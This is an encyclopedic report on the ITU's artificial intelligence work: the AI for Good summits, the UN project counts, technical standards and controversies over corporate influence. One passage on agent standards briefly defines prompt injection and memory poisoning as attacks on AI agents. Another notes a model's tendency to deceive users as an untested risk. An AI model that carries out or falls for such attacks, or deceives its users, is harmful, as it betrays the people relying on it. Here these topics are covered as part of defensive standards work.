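# The International Telecommunication Union and artificial intelligence: AI for Good, technical standards and UN governance

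## What the ITU is and how its AI work began, 2017 to 2022

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. It has 194 member states and its headquarters are in Geneva. Most of its work is technical. It allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits among countries, and it sets standards that let networks in different countries exchange calls and data. Since 2017 it has also worked on artificial intelligence (AI). It holds the annual AI for Good Global Summit, publishes technical standards on AI, compiles a list of the UN's own AI projects and, since 2025, has helped run the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI governance. Governments, companies and civil society groups disagree about how much of this work the ITU should do.

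### Structure and powers

The ITU is eighty years older than the UN. By the middle of the nineteenth century, telegraph lines linked the main towns of many countries, but operators had to stop each message at the border and translate it into the next country's system. Twenty states therefore signed the first International Telegraph Convention in Paris on 17 May 1865 and founded a union to oversee it. According to the ITU's overview of its history, radio also suffered from incompatible systems. In 1902 an American shore station refused a courtesy message sent from a ship by Prince Henry of Prussia to President Theodore Roosevelt, because the ship's radio was of a different type and nationality. A radio convention followed in 1906. The union adopted its present name in 1932 and became a UN specialised agency under a 1947 agreement.

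The ITU's work falls into three sectors. ITU-R handles radio spectrum and satellite orbits, ITU-T writes technical standards, and ITU-D helps developing countries build and regulate their networks. The Plenipotentiary Conference, a three-week meeting that the member states hold every four years, ranks above the sectors. It can amend the ITU's founding treaties, adopts its strategic and financial plans, and elects its management (ITU, 2024). It also elects the Council, a group of 48 states that meets every year in Geneva, approves budgets and supervises the organisation between conferences. Only member states vote in either body.

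Companies and universities can also join, for a fee. More than 1,000 organisations belong, and the ITU describes itself as the only UN agency open to the private sector in this way. A company that joins as a Sector Member can take part in every study group (a standing committee on one technical area) in its chosen sector. An Associate can take part in only one, and small firms pay a reduced rate for this. Universities pay a single reduced fee that covers all three sectors.

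The ITU's binding powers are narrow. The Radio Regulations, which govern the use of spectrum and orbits, are a treaty and bind the states that have joined it. ITU-T's standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary until a country writes them into its law. Under another ITU treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, a reference to a Recommendation does not give it "the same legal status as these Regulations". The ITU nonetheless finds that operators generally comply, partly because the standards guarantee that networks can connect. That incentive is strong for a telephone company, which needs other networks to accept its traffic, but much weaker for the developer of a language model. No treaty gives the ITU authority over AI companies, so it cannot license a model, inspect a laboratory or fine anyone. Its AI work consists of bringing people together, publishing standards and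 reports, and training officials.

### The first AI for Good summit

The ITU started its AI programme with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit organisation that offers large cash prizes for solving technical problems. XPRIZE was then running the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a multi-year contest for teams that apply AI to social problems. XPRIZE later wrote in an ITU publication that it had become a partner because discussion of AI for good needed many actors to move it forward. By then the contest had 34 active teams from ten countries, and their projects included preventing malaria and detecting low birth weight.

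Houlin Zhao, Secretary-General from 2015 to 2022, was the leading figure on the ITU's side. He opened the summit and signed the foreword to its report with Marcus Shingles, the head of XPRIZE. Frederic Werner, an ITU official, later became the programme's public voice, and GZERO Media's *Empowering local communities using AI* (2026) introduced him as its co-creator. The ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017) does not include him in its committee lists, which name Reinhard Scholl, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, and several people from outside the ITU. Amir Banifatemi, who led the Watson contest for XPRIZE, chaired the programme committee. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Peter Norvig, director of research at Google.

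The summit took place at the ITU from 7 to 9 June 2017, with about twenty UN agencies as partners. The ITU counted over 500 participants, a third of them women. It put the summit's media audience at over 100 million people, while IT World Canada's *The summit of AI for social good*, written by a participant, described the summit as "touching 300 plus million". There was also some showmanship. *Artificial Intelligence for Good sees development applications* (Cheney, 2017) pictured a human-like robot called Sophia giving an interview.

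Most of the talks were about uses of AI that already existed or seemed close. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described software that helps the nuclear test ban organisation tell explosions from earthquakes. Speakers from UN agencies and companies discussed satellite images of crops in Kenya, the prediction of cholera outbreaks, and armbands that monitor child nutrition. After the plenary talks, participants split into sixteen "breakthrough groups", each of which drew up suggestions on a subject such as hunger, smart cities, privacy or the future of work.

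The organisers focused on useful applications from the start. When ITU (2017) announced the summit in March, its stated aim was to speed up AI solutions to problems such as poverty, hunger and disease. These are all subjects of the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 objectives that UN members set for 2030. Two speakers argued for this focus. Peter Lee of Microsoft warned that industry might rush to build commercially valuable products and leave socially valuable ones behind, and Bengio wanted researchers to think beyond the next gadget. If the market neglects socially valuable uses, a public body has a reason to look for them. The theme also suited the two organisers. XPRIZE rewards working solutions, and the ITU has a mandate to help developing countries but none to police technology, so it could hold a meeting about applications without asking governments to accept new rules.

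The summit also covered risks. Russell compared a badly specified AI objective to the wish of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, pointed out that no multilateral standards covered military uses of AI. Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse, the UN's data laboratory, could imagine an international convention on AI, whereas Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington thought that any fixed set of rules would quickly become outdated. The summit took no decisions, so it could not settle that disagreement, but it produced a long list of suggestions, including model privacy laws and an AI laboratory patterned on CERN, the European particle physics centre.

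### From talks to projects, 2018 and 2019

Zhao said the first summit had sparked a dialogue and described the second, held from 15 to 17 May 2018, as action-oriented. In the ITU's planning document, *AI for Good Global Summit*, the first day was for demonstrations. On the second, "AI Breakthrough Teams" were to run working sessions, and on the third they were to pitch their projects to the whole meeting, which would give immediate feedback before a round of match-making. XPRIZE remained a partner, and the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, joined.

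In 2017, one of the groups proposed a repository of AI for Good case studies, activities and partnerships, so that people working on the same problem could find each other. By May 2018 this had become the AI Repository, which the ITU linked to from the summit's web page (ITU, 2018). AI Commons, another initiative from this period, was a plan to pool knowledge, data and methods so that someone with a problem would not have to start from nothing. In the introduction to *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2019* (ITU, 2019), the ITU credited the 2017 summit with giving rise to AI Commons, but still described it as an "enabling framework for collaboration" and named no project that it had delivered.

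Neither the AI Repository nor AI Commons seems to have become a lasting ITU programme. The ITU's March 2026 report to its Council on its AI activities, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, describes the organisation's knowledge and training programmes individually but mentions neither. Other projects now serve some of the same purposes. The ITU's AI for Good Sandbox offers shared computing power, open datasets and models, and an online catalogue of UN projects does part of the repository's job.

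### Online all year, 2020 to 2022

The pandemic ended the three-day format. ITU (2020) announced that the fourth summit would run online throughout the year, and the organisers called the new programme "all year, always online". XPRIZE was still a co-organiser, and Switzerland had become a partner. Webinars replaced the in-person event, so people could take part without travelling to Geneva. The ITU also built an online community platform, the Neural Network, which matches members with similar interests. According to the Wikipedia article *ITU AI for Good*, the summit moved onto the platform in 2022.

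The online programme continued after the pandemic. In its 2026 report to the Council, the ITU said that sessions ran almost daily and that the Neural Network had over 55,000 members in more than 180 countries. That is a large audience for an agency whose meetings had mostly drawn telecommunications specialists. But registering takes little effort, and the membership figure does not measure how many people went on to build or use anything.

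### Counting the UN's AI projects

The ITU's most quoted AI statistic grew out of the summits. During the 2018 summit the ITU met 32 other UN bodies to compare their work on AI. Afterwards 27 agencies, including the ITU, wrote short reports on their own work, which the ITU published as *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2018* (2018). The method has changed little since. Each agency fills in a template with its activities, the development goals they serve and some links, and the ITU collects the answers. The ITU stated in the first edition that the compendium was "not intended to produce an exhaustive inventory".

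An entry can be almost anything an agency considers AI work. One covers NET-VISA, which Russell had described at the summit. The nuclear test ban organisation put it into service in 2017 to help its analysts, and found that it detected 10 to 15 per cent more events than the older rule-based software, with a similar share of false alarms. The International Civil Aviation Organization reported that it was testing a chatbot that staff could ask whether they were on leave that day. The International Labour Organization's entry was mostly research about AI, including a study of its effect on jobs. A year later the Food and Agriculture Organization marked each of its projects by stage. An app that identifies sharks from a photograph of the fin was in use, while a tool for recognising fish species was only planned and appeared under a separate heading for possible projects.

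The ITU's *2021 UN Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Report* (2021) covered over 200 projects from 40 UN bodies. The count reached 406 in 2024, and the ITU's 500-page *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) listed 729 projects from 53 bodies, six of which had never contributed before. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of projects more than tripled while the number of contributing bodies grew by about a third, so the average per body rose from about five projects to nearly fourteen.

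Some of that rise must be real, given how quickly generative AI spread in those years. But the total also rises when an agency splits one programme into four entries or appoints someone to fill in the form for the first time. The count is reasonable evidence that AI work now reaches most of the UN system, but it does not show how many of the projects are in use, and the agencies describe their own projects, so it is poor evidence of results.

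The UN AI Resource Hub may make the entries easier to compare. The ITU built it with UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and the UN Development Programme. It turns the yearly volume into a public, searchable database that sorts projects under one standard set of categories. In March 2026 it held over 800 projects. Readers can look up which UN agencies are working on flood warnings, for example, which was hard to do in 500 pages of separate reports.

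### The Inter-Agency Working Group

Information for the Hub comes through the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI (IAWG-AI), in which UN bodies coordinate their AI work. The partner meetings around the early summits were a forerunner of sorts. More than thirty agencies took part under the ITU's lead and passed the first compendium on to the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of the UN's organisations meet. The High-Level Committee on Programmes, which prepares policy for that board, formalised such contacts by setting up the working group, with the ITU and UNESCO as co-chairs. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had meanwhile argued for closer international cooperation on AI in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of June 2020, which also proposed an advisory body with members from outside government.

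Only UN entities belong to the working group. ITU (2025) counted almost 50 members in November 2025, and the ITU reported over 60 to its Council the following March. Besides the Hub, the group has produced ethical principles for the UN system and a white paper on AI governance. The principles concern how UN organisations use AI, for instance when an agency decides who receives aid, and place no duty on governments or companies.

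## How the ITU makes AI standards, 2017 to 2026

The UN's ethical principles for AI are too general for an engineer to build to. ITU standards are meant to be more exact. They define terms, list what a system has to do or describe how to test it, so that a manufacturer can follow them and a buyer can name them in a contract.

### From proposal to Recommendation

A standard begins when a member submits a written proposal, called a contribution. If the study group for that field agrees to take up the subject, it opens a work item and appoints editors, who revise the draft as other members comment. The group decides by consensus.

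Recommendation F.748.44, which describes how to test foundation models (large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks), went through these steps in less than a year. According to the ITU's *Proposed new work item on Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024), China Telecom and China's industry ministry proposed the standard on 1 April 2024, two weeks before a meeting of Study Group 16, which then handled multimedia. The project later passed to the new Study Group 21, which gave its consent in January 2025, meaning it judged the text ready for a final review. The ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) dates the approval to 16 March 2025.

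Those last seven weeks were spent in the Alternative Approval Process, a fast route the ITU introduced in 2001. The secretariat posts the draft online, and member states and companies have four weeks to comment. If they raise only editorial points or none, the text becomes a Recommendation without a further meeting. Otherwise, experts revise it and post it for another three weeks. If the revised text still draws comments, it goes back to the study group. According to the ITU's *Standards approval*, approval now takes two months on average, compared with about four years for approval and publication until the mid-1990s. F.748.44 has the status "A", which according to the ITU's *About AAP* means that it was approved exactly as posted. This is weaker evidence of support than a vote, because no member has to declare itself in favour.

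The ITU reserves a slower, traditional route for texts with policy or regulatory implications (ITU, 2023). The study group "determines" that the draft is ready, the secretariat consults the member states, and the group decides at a later meeting, where one government's opposition can stop the text. The process takes about nine months, according to the IT Law Wiki. Study Group 17, which deals with security, uses this route by default for its main group of AI projects, so governments have more control over those projects than they had over F.748.44.

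Before the formal standards process begins, a study group can set up a focus group to explore a new subject. Anyone from an ITU member country can join for free. The focus group can publish reports and draft specifications, but only the study group can turn them into Recommendations.

ITU Recommendations are voluntary, but they can have a good deal of influence in the countries that had least to do with writing them. A country with a large standards institute can compare a new Recommendation with the alternatives. Many developing countries have no such institute, and the ITU's text may be the only one their officials have helped to write or can easily put into a tender. In the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a company that works on human rights online, argued that African states tend to follow China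 and the ITU because "they don't have the resources to develop standards themselves".

### Machine learning in 5G networks

The ITU's first AI focus group, set up in November 2017, studied machine learning in 5G and later networks. Operators wanted software that could predict traffic, find faults and save power. But each supplier collected data in its own way, and a model built for one part of a network could not easily run in another.

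Recommendation Y.3172, which came out of the group's work and was approved in 2019, describes a common architecture centred on a pipeline with seven kinds of component. For example, an operator may want to switch off base stations at night. The stations are the *source* and report how many phones they serve. A *collector* gathers the reports, a *preprocessor* cleans them, and a *model* predicts demand for the next hour. A *policy* component applies the operator's own rules, such as keeping coverage on every street. A *distributor* then sends instructions to the *sink*, here the same base stations, which carry them out.

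Y.3172 also includes an orchestrator and a sandbox outside the pipeline. The orchestrator decides where each component runs, so the collector can be near the antenna and the model in a distant data centre. The sandbox, a simulated or separate network, lets the operator train and test a model before using it on live traffic. Y.3172 names the parts and the connections between them so that an operator can buy the parts from different suppliers. It does not prescribe any algorithm.

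In 2020 the ITU began an AI/ML in 5G Challenge to try out such ideas. Companies and universities set problems and supplied data, and teams competed online to solve them. A Barcelona research group, for example, asked for a neural network that could predict how long data would take to cross a network, given its layout and traffic. The contests have since expanded to other subjects, including geospatial AI, and the ITU says thousands of students and professionals have taken part. The ITU also collects research through its Kaleidoscope conferences, whose 2018 theme was machine learning for 5G, and the free *ITU Journal*.

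It is hard to tell how much of this has reached working networks. An engineer could build a pipeline with the same seven parts without reading Y.3172, so similar designs in the field would not prove that anyone had adopted the standard.

### AI for Health and later groups

The focus group on AI for Health, which the ITU and the World Health Organization (WHO) started in 2018, had a more ambitious plan. Developers of medical AI usually report accuracy on data they chose themselves. A model may do well because its test cases resemble its training cases, or because the developer adjusted it until the score rose. Hospitals and regulators therefore cannot compare products.

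The group proposed independent benchmarks on undisclosed test data. For each medical task, such as recognising skin lesions or suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms, a topic group of doctors and developers would agree on the inputs, the answer format and the scoring. Hospitals in several countries would supply cases, and doctors would label them. A neutral host would keep the cases secret so that developers could not train on them. It would then run each developer's model on the cases and report the scores. Using cases from several countries would show whether a model failed on some populations.

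The plan depended on data that were hard to obtain. Hospitals had to release patient records, doctors had to agree on labels, and somebody had to replace the test cases as they leaked or went out of date. The topic group on symptom checkers started with invented patients and very simple models, which tested the benchmarking software but could not show whether any real product was safe. The focus group produced prototype tools, as well as guidance on ethics, regulation and clinical evaluation. Some of that guidance went into WHO publications. The permanent international testing service that the plan called for does not seem to have been created.

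The group closed in 2023. Its successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, brings in the World Intellectual Property Organization and has the broader purpose of promoting guidelines, cooperation and wider participation. Its 2025 workshop covered examples of medical AI, intellectual property management and a technical brief on traditional medicine, according to the ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025). The emphasis has moved from measuring products to advising on them, which does not require patient data.

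Several other focus groups followed the same pattern. One on self-driving cars started from the "Molly problem", in which an empty car hits a girl crossing the road and there are no witnesses, and asked what people should be able to explain from the car's records. A Global Initiative on resilience to natural hazards succeeded the group on natural disasters. Another, on food systems, succeeded the group on agriculture, and the ITU announced it with three UN food agencies in July 2025. The group on the environment studied the energy that AI uses and might save, and Study Group 5 now has a standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems. A group on autonomous networks studied networks that configure and repair themselves. A current group works on "AI-native" networks, whose designers build AI in from the start.

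### The dispute over facial recognition

In late 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. The newspaper saw a commercial motive, since developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, and China had agreed to supply many of them with infrastructure and surveillance equipment under its Belt and Road Initiative. Segal (2019) noted in *Cyber Week Review* that the United States had already blacklisted ZTE and Dahua on security grounds.

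Human rights campaigners called the proposals a threat to civil liberties, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019). A surveillance standard can list the functions a camera system must have, such as storing faces or matching them against a database. If a government copies that list into a tender, the police may get those functions before there is any debate about whether they should have them.

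Such standards can still be defended. A city that buys cameras to a common specification can change its software supplier later, and a technical specification does not make any use of the cameras lawful. The subject was also not new to the ITU, which had approved Recommendation F.743.1, on "intelligent visual surveillance", in 2015. But this defence is strongest where a court or a data protection authority can limit what the police do with the equipment, since without either, the purchasing specification may be the only rule that applies.

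The leaked documents also showed that European and American companies had left much of the ITU's work to Chinese companies. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* noted that European and American companies take part heavily in other standards bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's basic protocols, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

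### A benchmark for foundation models

In October 2024, the assembly that governs ITU-T met in New Delhi and gave AI a formal place in this system by adopting a new resolution on it. The title of the ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) includes the phrase "in support of telecommunications/information and communication technologies", which ties the AI work to the ITU's own field. That field is wide, however, and five months later the ITU approved F.748.44, which applies to general-purpose models, including those unrelated to networks.

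F.748.44 gives evaluators six things to test: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. The ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* explains that the test set should include multiple-choice and subjective questions at different levels of difficulty. Evaluators can score answers automatically or by hand. The six categories are sensible for a company choosing a model, but none specifically covers dangers such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or its tendency to deceive users.

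Later texts fill in some of the gaps. Recommendation F.748.77, from December 2025, sets out the whole assessment procedure, from analysing the purpose to publishing the results, and adds security to the criteria. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, and China Mobile proposed guidelines for a security benchmark. Study Group 17 agreed them in June 2026 as a technical report, which has less standing than a Recommendation.

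CAICT also leads the effort to turn F.748.44 into a working test system. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the system's backers describe it as global public infrastructure for evaluating AI. An international initiative to develop it further began at the AI for Good summit in July 2026. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry that proposed the standard with China Telecom. China Telecom builds models of its own, and its research institute publishes a quarterly ranking of general-purpose models, according to one of its staff in a discussion recorded by BenchCouncil, a benchmarking association. Because of these ties, outsiders need to see the questions and the scoring before they can trust a result, although the ties alone do not make the tests wrong.

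The ITU's 2025 standards report identified several problems with AI testing. Standards bodies use vocabularies that only partly overlap, which makes results hard to compare across borders, and most benchmarks measure accuracy or speed. Developers also update their models so often that a yearly certificate quickly goes out of date. The report suggested a shared glossary as a first step and proposed that the ITU could lead international cooperation on testing. A Recommendation can fix the categories of a test for years, but the test will still need new questions during that time.

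### Deepfakes and watermarks

Work on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI) depends more directly on shared formats. A camera can attach a signed record of where and when it took a picture, an image generator can hide a watermark in its output, and detection software can look for traces of manipulation. The record and the watermark are of little use if the websites where the image later appears cannot read them.

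The ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) therefore formed the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration with other standards groups. In July 2025 the collaboration released a technical paper that maps existing standards and a policy paper for governments. Neither paper is a standard. A year later Study Group 17 considered implementation guidelines for digital watermarking, which were not approved at the end of the traditional approval route. At the same meeting the group started a project on how to evaluate deepfake detectors.

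### AI agents and robots

Study Group 17 now gives much of its attention to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by acting on a user's behalf. An online shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know whose agent it is, how much it may spend and who is responsible for a mistake. Existing login systems were designed for people, devices and ordinary applications. An agent may also pass part of its task to another agent, which then needs some proof that it is authorized to act.

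The ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) lists 25 projects in this area, 17 of which began in June 2026. One would define a standard set of data for an agent's identity, including links to the person or company that controls it. Another covers calls from agents to outside tools. A planned report on the agent framework OpenClaw covers attacks such as prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains hidden instructions, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information for the agent to use later. Study Group 17 approved none of the 25 at its June meeting. The most advanced, a general text on security requirements for AI systems, had only reached determination.

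A focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, launched on 9 July 2026, is to supply the groundwork. Its co-chairs are Debora Comparin of the French company Thales and Amir Banifatemi, who had chaired the programme committee of the first AI for Good summit. The group plans to produce common definitions, designs for identity and trust systems, security benchmarks and a roadmap for future standards (ITU, 2026). The Secure Identity Alliance's *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026* listed the group's first meeting for 30 November and 1 December in Paris. The Next Web (2026) expected companies to have set their own standards by the time the group reports, which seems likely, since they are already selling agents.

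In February 2026, Study Group 21 set up another focus group on embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body such as a robot. The focus group's working groups cover data, models, connections between components, safe interaction with people and benchmarking, with separate teams for factories, homes and hospitals. Its leaders are Chinese, and the ITU scheduled its third meeting for October in Hangzhou.

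### Work with other standards bodies

ISO and IEC, which write standards for most other industries, also have a large AI programme, and their work may well overlap with the ITU's. The three organisations held their first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi in October 2024. At the second, in December 2025, they adopted the Seoul Statement on the development of international AI standards. They also share a searchable database, which includes IEEE and IETF documents and held over 800 standards and technical publications by March 2026. Developers can use it to find existing standards, but it does not settle which one to use when two cover the same subject.

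The ITU counts over 470 "AI standards and related publications in development or published". The figure includes technical reports and drafts as well as finished standards, and some drafts are never approved, as happened with the watermarking guidelines. Many of the finished texts are also narrower than the label "AI standards" suggests. Study Group 12, for example, works on models that estimate the quality of a phone call. JPEG AI, an image format that Study Group 21 shares with ISO and IEC, compresses pictures with a neural network.

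### Who writes the standards and who uses them

Supporters see standards as a way for countries to cooperate when they cannot agree on a treaty. At the 2026 summit, Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, called them the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI governance. Engineers from rival countries can agree on a test method or a data format without first agreeing on what AI is for. Philippe Metzger, the head of the IEC, added that companies that follow international standards gain credibility, customers and easier access to finance.

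In the same article, Stokel-Walker raised the objection that whoever writes a benchmark decides what counts as safe or capable. Seizo Onoe, who directs the standardization bureau, has given assurances that "all participants' voices are heard" and that every step needs consensus. That protects the members who take part. ITU (2026) recorded 221 contributions from members at Study Group 17's meeting in June 2026. South Korea accounted for 78.3 of them and China for 72.6, together about two-thirds of the total, with jointly written papers apparently split between countries. The United Kingdom supplied 18.5, and seven African countries together supplied 8.3.

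South Korea submitted more than China, and the study group's chair, Arnaud Taddei, works for Broadcom, an American company. Neither fact supports the simplest worry, that China controls the ITU's standards. Taddei complained at the 2026 summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, whereas the Chinese "have planned it, they have organized themselves". China's lead is clearer in foundation-model testing and embodied AI, where Chinese institutions proposed the work and now run it. Other members could contest that lead by sending people and drafts, but many African governments cannot afford to.

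There is little evidence that anyone uses the ITU's AI standards. In July 2026, *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026), from the RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, described a Central Asian sandbox for AI benchmarking that the RCC runs with two Russian universities. The sandbox shows interest in the ITU's approach more than adoption of a particular Recommendation. Older ITU standards are used far more widely. X.509, the digital certificate format that Study Group 17 maintains, helps secure almost every web page because browsers and websites needed a common way to prove identity. AI agents may create a similar need, but most of the leading agents come from American companies, and the United States supplied only one of the 221 contributions in June.

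## The AI for Good summits since 2023, their partners and their critics

American AI companies contribute little to the ITU's standards, but they send senior executives to its summit. In July 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the summit returned to Geneva as a large in-person event. It has since become a trade fair and a diplomatic meeting as well as a conference, and much of the criticism of the ITU's AI programme concerns companies' role in it.

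### From robots to governance

The 2023 summit took place on 6 and 7 July. The ITU organised it with 40 UN agencies and the Swiss government, according to the Broadband Commission's *Commissioners at the AI for Good Summit 2023*. It is best remembered for a press conference at which nine humanoid robots answered reporters' questions beside their makers. Sophia, the robot from the first summit, said that humanoid robots could lead more efficiently than people, then revised its answer when its creator disagreed. Grace, a robot dressed as a nurse, said it would not replace any jobs. The organisers did not make clear to what extent people had written the answers in advance. Some of the robots could recite prepared lines as well as generate new ones, so the session was poor evidence of what they could do.

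In 2024 the ITU added a political programme, holding the first AI Governance Day for ministers, regulators, companies and researchers on 29 May, the day before that year's summit. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who had succeeded Houlin Zhao as Secretary-General in January 2023, justified the new subject by citing an ITU survey in which 85 per cent of member states had no AI regulations or policies, according to Digital Watch's summary of her speech, *Welcome address*.

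The following year's meeting, now called the AI Governance Dialogue, had 53 UN partners. The head of the United Arab Emirates' telecommunications regulator and France's special envoy for AI chaired it, and it ended with their summary. In 2026 the UN's own Global Dialogue replaced it in the week's programme.

Attendance has grown, though the published totals overstate the summit's size. ITU (2025) counted over 11,000 participants from 169 countries, and the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reported over 12,000 from 177. Both totals include people who came for meetings of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development that began in 2003 and holds its yearly forum in the same week. The ITU does not say how many came for AI.

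For the 2026 exhibition, ITU (2026) advertised 20,000 square metres of floor space and more than 200 demonstrations. The ITU also began charging for entry that year. In a circular to its members, ITU (2025) said that government delegations, UN agencies, civil society delegations and people under 18 would still get in free, and that companies and universities belonging to the ITU would pay less.

### The dispute over Abeba Birhane's keynote

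Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in AI systems and leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave a keynote titled "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism" at the summit on 8 July 2025. A week earlier, AI scholars and human rights advocates had issued an open letter, *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*, calling on the UN to stop lending legitimacy to companies that they accused of enabling war crimes.

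Most of what is known about the dispute comes from Birhane. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, wrote that she had sent the organisers an abstract over a month before the event and her slides a week before. They raised no objection until about two hours before the talk, when she arrived to rehearse. They then gave her a choice between an on-stage interview without slides and a heavily altered presentation.

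For the next hour they went through the slides together. Birhane took out references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and cut a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data. She refused to remove a slide headed "No AI for War Crimes", which carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that the organisers proposed adding hundreds of other logos so that the slide would not incriminate those five companies in particular. When she declined, they told her to withdraw, but changed their minds about ten minutes later. Birhane suspects this was because they had heard another speaker suggest that she call the New York Times.

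She gave the talk with that slide still in it. Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025) summarised her argument that algorithms harm marginalised people wherever governments and companies use them, mainly citing systems that allocate welfare. She also described firms that sold "AI-powered" products while relying on human workers. The organisers' video lacks the first five or six minutes, and Birhane says they gave no reason. Later that year MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival, invited her to give the uncut version, according to Computer Says Maybe's *Abeba Birhane*.

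The ITU told Coda Story that every speaker was free to give "personal viewpoints" on technology's place in society. Coda Story pointed out that the ITU did not deny having demanded cuts. Birhane said that nobody from the ITU had contacted her or apologised.

The ITU may have had unstated reasons. Israel is a member state, audiences can take a main-stage keynote as the host's own opinion, and the companies might have complained about an accusation of war crimes. But the organisers had the slides for a week and could have raised any of these concerns then. Their offer to accept the slide with hundreds more logos suggests they minded the naming of particular companies more than the accusation itself, which is hard to reconcile with welcoming all personal viewpoints.

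Birhane concluded more broadly that companies now decide what "good" means at the summit. Of the 82 main-stage speakers she counted that year, 37 came from industry, which was less than a majority but far more than the five from universities and three from civil society organisations. The count covers only one stage in one year and cannot show who chose the speakers or whether any company paid for a place.

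### Sponsors and funders

What companies pay to sponsor the summits, and what they get in return, is largely unknown. Birhane told Goudarzi that the organisers take pride in the number of sponsorships, but the ITU identified no commercial sponsor in its closing statements for 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 statement it named only the Swiss government as co-convener and "over 50 UN partners" as supporters. The ITU's March 2026 report to its Council also gives no sponsorship fees or terms. These documents don't show whether a sponsor receives a stand, a speaking slot or a say in the programme. The answer matters to the Birhane case because a sponsor named on her slide would have had a claim on the organisers that other companies did not.

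The ITU is more open about who supports individual projects. Its partners in a plan for AI clubs in African schools are Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and the i.am Angel Foundation, set up by the musician will.i.am, who is also the ITU's goodwill ambassador for AI skills. In the same report, the ITU told the Council that it had asked for extra money to sustain and expand its AI work. An agency seeking extra money has an incentive to keep its corporate partners content, whether or not they ask for favours.

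### The AI for Good Global Commission

In 2026 the ITU gave business leaders a more formal role. The AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting at the summit on 8 July. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the American software company Salesforce. Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair, and the ITU provides the secretariat.

ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* listed 44 founding members. Twenty-seven come from companies or investment firms, including the chief executives of Amazon and Nvidia, a co-founder of Anthropic and the head of the Chinese equipment maker ZTE. One member runs the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Eight hold office in national governments, four of them African, and six work for international organisations. The other two lead non-profit organisations.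 Jesper Brodin chairs the B Team, a group of business leaders, and Eric Salobir, a Catholic priest, heads the Human Technology Foundation. The list includes no university researchers and nobody from OpenAI, Meta or the American or Chinese governments.

The AI for Good Global Commission can only advise. Its *Strategic Overview* states that its purpose is to help find "practical pathways" to trusted and useful AI. Its subjects range from the supply of data in different languages to the effect of generative AI on young people's judgment. Members are to meet once a year at the summit and issue calls to action. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that Kagame said at the launch that success would depend on public and private bodies working together. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* expressed doubt that such a varied group could agree on concrete goals, and suggested it might do best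 at bringing AI to people who lack internet access.

That was also the field of its model, the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010 to promote internet access. Stokel-Walker saw this precedent as a warning, because 2.2 billion people, about a quarter of the world, are still offline after 15 years of advocacy. The comparison is a little harsh, since far more people were offline in 2010. But operators also built networks and phones became cheaper, so how much the Commission contributed is unknown.

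Civil society groups objected to the membership at once. On 9 July the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published an open letter to Bogdan-Martin from more than 45 organisations and individuals, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026). The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group. The *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* asked for independent civil society and academic participation within the Commission and a regular way to bring outside expertise into its work. It also asked the ITU to explain how the Commission relates to the UN's Scientific Panel, Global Dialogue and other initiatives.

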